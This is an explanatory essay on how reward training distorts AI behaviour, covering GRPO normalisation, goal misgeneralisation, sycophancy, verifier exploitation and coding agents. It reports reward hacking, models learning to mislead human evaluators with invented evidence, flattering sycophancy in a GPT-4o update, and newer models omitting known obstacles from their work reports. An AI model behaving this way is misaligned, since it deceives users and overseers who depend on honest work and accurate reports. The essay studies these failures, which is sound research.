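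The link to human raters is less certain. Shapira and colleagues measured reward models' preferences but collected no human comparisons on the same prompts, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models often disagree with people. Some of the gap could therefore have arisen when the reward models learned from the comparisons, rather than in the comparisons themselves, but either way it was in the reward before any agent trained on it.

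Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac1\eta\,\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

where *m* is the average of *e*<sup>η*R*</sup> among the untrained model's agreeing or correcting answers. With the steady gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20 per cent. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the original model, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. It stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce what was there. They derived the correction without testing it, although Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024. It requires something that can detect agreement with a false claim during training, and an agent could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes.

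### When one part of the reward varies more than another

The covariance identity also implies that dimensions grow at different speeds. If two dimensions are independent, each grows at a rate of *r<sub>i</sub>* times its variance. With equal reward weights, a dimension whose standard deviation is 1 grows 100 times as fast at first as one whose standard deviation is 0.1.

The same imbalance appears in GRPO. When the reward is a sum of components, GRPO usually adds them up first and normalises only the total, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how closely each component *R<sub>i</sub>* follows the resulting advantage *A* in a large group:

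$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of the component and σ that of the total. If the components are independent, this is simply σ<sub>i</sub>/σ. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of √1.01, or about 1.005. The correlations are therefore 0.995 for the component that varies more and about 0.1 for the other. If the two components compete, with a correlation of −0.5, the second figure becomes −0.42, and training initially pushes the less variable component down.

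Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. The Llama model stopped using Japanese in some translations, and one written entirely in English scored 0.99 for readability. The table shows the Llama model's average results on new texts. Another language model judged how often each trained version beat the original model.

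| Version of the model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The GRPO version wrote worse translations but earned the highest total reward. GRPO also earned the highest total for the other two models. Dividing the total by a single number doesn't change the relative weights of its components, so an extra 0.1 for readability still counts as much as an extra 0.1 for accuracy. The agent followed a reward that was too easy to raise by improving readability. This is reward hacking, but the results show no sign of a salience bias in the learner.

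Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simpler test with 50 possible actions and three reward signals that differed greatly in noise. GRPO learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Since the same action was best on average for all three, the result mostly shows that noise in one signal obscured the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards can add a bias, because the divisor differs between questions. Suppose that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and good formatting gets 0.1. On a question that the model always gets wrong, half its answers are well formatted. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. On another question, every answer is well formatted and half are correct, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Formatting has a tenth of the reward weight of correctness but produces updates of the same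 size. If most questions are too hard or too easy for correctness to vary, the model will mostly learn formatting. This matters when training is short or when improving formatting reduces correctness.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average without dividing, which keeps the updates in proportion to the reward, but it can fail to teach part of a task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for using the required format. The model used the right format in 76 per cent of cases when trained with ordinary GRPO, but never learned it with Dr. GRPO, which they attribute to unstable training.

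### Normalising each component separately

*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both address this by normalising each reward component within the group and then adding the results. Two independent components then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the total, however much they originally varied. Liu and colleagues apply the reward weights after normalising, so a weight of 2 doubles a component's influence whatever its units.

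Normalising each reward component separately changes which answers training favours. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, points out that two answers with the same total reward can then receive different advantages. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward adds 0.1 to the advantage on the first component and 1 on the second. This may be an improvement if the original units were arbitrary, but it distorts a correct reward if they reflected how much each component matters. Separate normalisation also turns a trivial formatting difference into a full-sized advantage when nothing else varies between the answers to a question.

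Other methods refine the idea. *CorrGRPO* (2026) still adjusts for how strongly the rewards move together, but keeps their scales from affecting the adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescales each rubric criterion within the group before weighting it, because an answer with one error and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. A threshold keeps the rescaling from giving full credit when every answer fails, and failing an essential criterion cancels the whole reward. The resulting models did better than models trained only on verified final answers, but the two differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rescaling.

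### Easy rewards and reward weights

Liu and colleagues report what looks like the clearest case of an agent ignoring its reward weights. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was much easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell before later recovering.

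They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the weight on length cut from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5. It clearly rose on AIME, the competition problems, only at 0.25. They conclude that a model may keep pursuing an easy reward even when developers give it less weight.

The paper's figures are also consistent with another explanation. When the length reward counted only for correct answers, the GDPO-trained model scored 57.7 per cent on AIME and 12.3 per cent of its answers were too long. With the ordinary length reward, it scored 53.1 per cent and only 0.2 per cent were too long. The more accurate model gains 4.6 points of correctness and loses 12.1 points of length compliance, so under the ordinary reward it gets a higher total reward only if the length weight is below 4.6/12.1, or 0.38. An agent that followed its reward exactly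 would therefore choose the shorter answers at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 and the more accurate ones at 0.25, which is roughly what happened. This calculation can't rule out a bias, because it uses test results instead of training rewards and compares only two policies, but insensitivity to a weight isn't enough to establish one.

The early drop in correctness is better evidence that agents learn easy things first. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar inside a language model after a short training run. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that weakened represented the objects and units in the problem. Adding the strengthened features to the original model reproduced most of the gain from training. Much of that gain came from writing answers in a form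 the grading program could read. The reward did favor this formatting, since unreadable answers earned no reward.

### When two goals earn the same reward

Sometimes the reward doesn't determine what the agent should learn, because two features occur together throughout training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still avoid obstacles but seemed to be pursuing a position instead of the coin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

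The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, but the difference can be small. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that just kept moving or jumping right collected it in 55.50 per cent.

The reward function in CoinRun was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But a reward for reaching the end would have been the same on every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals. Varying the coin's position helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it anywhere. However, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the wrong goal can persist when situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare. If the coin is away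 from the end in one level in 100, and an agent that ignores it and runs right still hits it in half of those levels, the agent loses only 0.5 per cent of the reward.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar test on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with the correct answer always in position A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the positions shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the questions right. Without the biased training, it chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut of choosing A.

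Some models could still solve the problems. In 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, another model judged that the written reasoning reached the right answer but the final choice was wrong. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found this in 19 per cent. The bias toward A also appeared in a small test of general knowledge, where Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the version trained on shuffled positions. After 200 more training steps on shuffled questions, some models recovered and others kept much of the bias.

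The two goals didn't earn quite the same reward, so this falls just short of showing that language models prefer the easier of two equally rewarded goals. A model that solved 82 per cent of the problems would earn 82 per cent of the correctness reward, while one that always chose A would earn all of it. The shortcut therefore earned more reward for any model that made mistakes. The larger Qwen models had less to gain from it, which may partly explain why they resisted it, although Mishra and colleagues caution that size alone doesn't determine how susceptible a model is.

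The same ambiguity arises when reward models learn from comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that reward models relied on an irrelevant feature because people favoured it on average or because it happened to accompany real quality. Training on pairs of answers labelled as equally good reduced this reliance overall.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

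Goal misgeneralisation fits Alex Turner's argument that reward "has the mechanistic effect of chiseling cognition into the agent's network", as quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action that earned it. In CoinRun, each coin strengthened a routine for running right. That routine keeps working without reward once training ends, and it need not represent reward.

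If this is right, nothing guarantees that behavioural weights will match reward weights. The formula for the best policy assumes that training takes every possible answer into account. In practice, a reward affects an agent only through the actions it tries, and the agent learns to use features sooner if the network already computes them easily. Training could therefore put more weight on salient dimensions than the reward does, though we can't tell from this argument how much more.

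The essay itself describes a pressure in the other direction, since researchers who want high-scoring agents discard training methods that produce poor ones and keep those that come closer to maximising reward. It also describes a captive whom aliens train to predict text. To avoid further brain surgery, the captive copies the answers from a card left in view. A trained system with aims of its own could likewise pursue high scores during training without valuing them. One commenter distinguishes agents that explicitly seek reward from agents that only act as if they do. Behavioural weights describe only an agent's choices, so measuring them doesn't require knowing which kind of agent it is.

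### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would keep the reward weights fixed and change only how noticeable a dimension is. A language model could write product descriptions from data sheets, each containing three measurements and three warranty terms. A program would award one point for every fact stated correctly, so the reward would not depend on what an evaluator noticed. A strict word limit would force the model to leave some facts out. In half the training runs, the measurements would appear in bold at the top of the sheet and the warranty terms deep in a paragraph. In the other half, the researchers would reverse this.

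After training, the experimenters would offer the model choices such as two measurements against one warranty term, and estimate the behavioural weights from its choices. If the reward weights are equal, and each prominent fact raises the log-odds of a choice by 3 while each other fact raises them by 1.5, the excess is log 2. A reward that gives twice as much weight to the less prominent facts would be a stricter test, because favouring the prominent ones would then lower the agent's reward. Testing on sheets that display all facts alike would show whether the preference persists without the difference in display.

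The experiment would need to rule out several other causes. Before training, the model should be able to find both kinds of fact when asked, and should mention them equally often. How often it mentions them should also vary equally, since the covariance identity predicts faster growth for whatever varies more. Training for different lengths would distinguish a lasting bias from a slow start. Repeating the training without dividing by the group's standard deviation would show whether GRPO was responsible.

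No study appears to have done this with a language model. The nearest template is *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which used networks that sort examples into two classes without any reward. The researchers independently varied how reliably a feature indicated the class and how easily the network could extract it. They made a feature easier to extract by, for example, enlarging its contribution to the input or giving it more space in an image. They measured how much more a network relied on the easier feature than the statistically best classifier would. When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the easier one, and when it was sufficiently easier to extract, they did so even if it was less reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper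 networks showed more.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest experiment with reward. Agents learned to find an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. No other object in the maze earned reward, so colour and shape predicted it equally well. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairings, with 100 attempts each. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairings predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the others.

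Agents generally gave more weight to shape than to colour, and they gave the least weight to black, the colour of the maze walls. Brown and Young fitted a model of how strongly each feature attracts learning. In its simplest form, and for an agent that starts with no preferences, the model implies that training on a red cross gives the shape about twice the weight of the colour. For a black cross, the shape gets almost seven times the weight of the colour. A diamond attracts learning less strongly than a cross, and an agent trained on a red diamond gives slightly more weight to red than to the shape.

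These agents weight equally rewarded features according to how easily they learn them. But colour and shape always appeared together, so the agents could favour one without losing any reward. This work did not test whether a noticeable feature can outweigh one that earns more reward. The agents were also small image-processing networks, each trained only once, and a preference for shape over colour may be specific to such networks.

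Their results also give a reason to account for training history in an experiment on language models. Agents that trained on one object and then another kept some of their preference for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, that preference grew stronger and the agents learned less about the new features. Before reward training, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and has often gone through other rounds of training, so the same reward could produce different behavioural weights in models with different histories.

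## How large is the distortion in language models and coding agents?

Nobody can list every value weight for a realistic task, so researchers usually measure reward distortion in language models indirectly. They compare the training score with a more careful judgement not used in training. If both rise, the agent is getting better at the task, but if only the training score rises, it is learning to satisfy whoever or whatever gives that score. The careful judgement may come from an answer key, an expert or a stronger AI judge, and any errors in it make the measurement less accurate.

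### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems that had 34 tests on average.

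The question-answering model was trained with RLHF in two separate runs from the same starting point. One run used a reward model fitted to judgements people made on this kind of task without a time limit. The other used a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

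The researchers then recruited people to judge work the models produced before and after training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to the questions. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

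| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

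Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the run, so a few gullible people don't explain it either.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for a wrong answer and supported it with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first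 test.

This resembles deceptive inflation, in which training raises an agent's apparent return by making evaluators overrate its work. The programming model never saw the evaluators' own tests during training, but learning to pass two easy tests was enough for it to pass other easy tests too.

### The same training with a better reward

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for choosing the right answer or for passing all of a problem's tests. Human evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The evaluators' tendency to approve wrong outputs increased much less than in the other runs.

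This comparison changes the reward but keeps the same starting model and training method, so it is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused most of the extra error. Rewarding right answers also introduced a smaller distortion. That reward did not depend on the arguments, which were generally unconvincing, so many evaluators said they were unsure. In programming, where there was no separate argument, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

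The percentages may not apply to current models. A much more capable model can earn approval more often by being right, so it has less to gain from misleading anyone. It can also write more persuasive arguments when it is wrong. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, and its evaluators had only a few minutes per verdict.

### A lenient verifier

When people can't judge every answer, developers often have a verifier model check each one against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked separately at two weaknesses of this method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The verifier may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, and the rubric may leave out something that matters.

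The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards.

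Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit the panel unanimously rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k r_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k r_k\,N_k}$$

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the reward weight of criterion *k*, *N<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the verifier has newly credited it, and *J<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three panel members find the answer doesn't meet it. If the verifier newly credits five criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects two, the rate is 40 per cent.

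| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, wrongly gave credit in 10.3 per cent of its verdicts before training, yet by the end almost two thirds of its new credit was wrong. Training reinforces whatever earns credit, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The two larger models that the researchers trained, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern in medicine, with rates that also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

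A rising rate may not mean that the agent fools the verifier more often, because the rate also rises when real improvements run out. The panel's scores suggest that they did. In medicine under the weak verifier, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept climbing. By the panel's scores, the final model still met more criteria than the original, but training after step 250 made it slightly worse.

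Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. The weak verifier's final improvement was about three fifths of the strong verifier's.

The researchers used another language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6 per cent, the verifier credited something the answer merely implied or left unsupported, such as a recommendation without the reason the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong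 one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

The strong verifier's true error rate is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because the strong verifier agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may have been deserved.

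In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in a newer generation of Qwen models. The study comes from the same company, Scale AI, and shares an author, so it isn't fully independent. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on questions from other collections, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600. On research questions in science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent at step 600.

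A judge that is too strict or too generous by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, because its scores would still rise and fall with the quality of the answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could produce it. The loss also varied widely, from about 3 points in medicine to more than 20 in science, even with the same verifier and starting model.

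### Knowing when to stop

A panel of expensive models can reveal when training stops helping, but many developers can't afford to consult one throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the model being trained. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculate how probable the same model finds each answer with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

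$$\Delta=\operatorname{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

where ℓ(*y*) is the average log-probability per token of answer *y*. The gap is normally below zero, because these answers suit the instructions that produced them. As it approaches zero, the model is writing without the rubric much as it would if it could read the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The weak verifier's score did not reveal this peak, since it was highest at or near the end of training. The practical benefit of tracking the gap was modest. In medicine under the weak verifier, stopping when the gap peaked would have left the model at most 0.13 points below the panel's best score, on a 100-point scale. Relying on the verifier would have left it 0.45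 to 1.81 points below, depending on the model's size.

The gap measures how closely the model matches its own attempt to follow the rubric, so it doesn't capture anything the rubric omits. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

The panel compared answers from the original model and from the final medical model trained with the strong verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

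| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In the comparison without a rubric, judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Recent AI judges also tend to penalise padding, so the 78.4 per cent might have been lower with more neutral instructions or with human readers. But the trained model's answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims, which a patient could reasonably object to.

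Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that require checking for errors or avoiding something undesirable carried 8.6 per cent. The rest fitted neither group. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead.

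| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All criteria about what to include | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| All criteria about errors and what to avoid | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers improved the most, although they carried little weight. A model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer, but it has to fit each factual statement to the question. An agent that followed its reward exactly would also make the easiest gains first, so this pattern isn't evidence of a salience bias in the learner.

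The evidence linking the rubrics' balance to the decline in quality is correlational. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Individual claims may therefore have been about as reliable as before, but the scale for factual correctness counted mistakes, so a longer answer could score lower simply because it made more claims.

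Overall quality fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on things to include, but this can't have caused the smaller decline, because the researchers hadn't trained the model on those rubrics and the judges who rated quality didn't see them. The difference must have another cause, such as the prompts. The result therefore supports the researchers' explanation less than it appears to, though they regard it as consistent with that explanation.

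Both verifiers used the same rubrics, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much of the damage came from the verifier and how much from the rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points under the weak verifier and about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. The stronger verifier therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The incomplete rubric may explain the rest, but there was only one training run for each combination. Training otherwise identical models on rubrics with different balances would test this directly.

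### Code that passes its tests

The people who maintain a codebase check a coding agent's changes more thoroughly than a benchmark's tests do. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 24.2 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions.

METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. Without this adjustment, the difference is 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that a little under 60 per cent of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged a little over 20 per cent.

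The maintainers reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Some of their objections were to the code's style or its disregard for the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. In other cases the change did not fix the problem or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. The mix of objections differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

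METR also found that the success rate judged by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the rate judged by tests. It treats this as weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that were the best available at release. An earlier METR study used 18 much larger tasks, whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed the code in the earlier study, so its results aren't strictly comparable.

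Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the grading criteria into requirements that would block a change and qualities that are only desirable. A change that fails any blocking requirement scores zero, and any other change gets the weighted share of criteria it meets. Some checks go beyond the usual tests. For instance, the benchmark runs the agent's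 own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault.

One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text as with the approach the maintainer wanted. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. A test of the program's current behaviour can't detect this, so the maintainer's preference became a blocking requirement.

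Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43 per cent more blocking requirements and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
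| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, so the best agents still fall well short of what maintainers want. Models that scored similarly on the earlier version are now far apart. The drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of unstated requirements alone, because the tasks also became larger, with human reference solutions changing 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines than before.

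### Training or ability?

An agent might write code that passes tests but disappoints maintainers because training with test-based rewards led it to neglect everything else, because it can't do better, or because it could do better but lacks information about what this project's maintainers want.

The most direct evidence that training can cause such neglect comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared a small programming model before and after training on two easy tests. After training, its incorrect programs were more complex and less modular. METR and Cognition tested finished products, whose developers don't publish their full rewards, so their results can't separate the effect of those rewards from everything else that went into the models.

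Lack of information probably explains part of the gap. METR gave each model a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers, and it thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems. In the medical experiment, the untrained model's answers scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't, so it could already meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were. In the warning task, Claude Opus 4.8 could surely have written the version the maintainer wanted, which is no harder to write, but it didn't recognise that the difference mattered.

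Limited ability must also play a part, at least on the larger tasks, because finding a second copy of a bug in an unfamiliar project takes skill as well as care. The models that do best on FrontierCode 2.0 are among the strongest in general, which fits this explanation, though their developers may also have used better rewards.

No published figure divides the gap among these causes. To estimate their shares, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on tests alone and the other on tests plus maintainers' criteria. They would then give new tasks to both copies and the original model, with and without explicit instructions about quality. If the copy trained on tests alone wrote worse code than the original, the reward would be the cause. If explicit instructions closed the gap, the copy would have kept the ability but stopped using it unprompted. If all three wrote poor code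 even with instructions, the main problem would be a lack of ability.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Distortion has also appeared in widely used products. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings.

Later reporting supports part of this explanation. To Vima's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025), a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had begun to rely more on one-click feedback from users and less on professional evaluators, and that this contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The change also greatly increased the number of daily ChatGPT users, an increase that one person who had worked on the model described as striking. Critics said the model had worsened some users' serious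 mental health problems.

The cause is better established here than in most cases involving commercial models, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and identified a specific reward. The direction of the effect also fits what experiments have found about rewards that favour agreement. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that had every change except the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings. The growth in daily users also doesn't show that the model served people better, since users may return to an assistant because it flatters them rather than because it helps them.

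OpenAI kept using this kind of feedback. In December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", believing the company had dealt with the worst effects.

### Obstacles missing from the reports of GPT-6.2

When an agent works for hours on its own, its final report may be all that the user reads. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two of the company's tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's capabilities and risks, as saying that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting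 their work".

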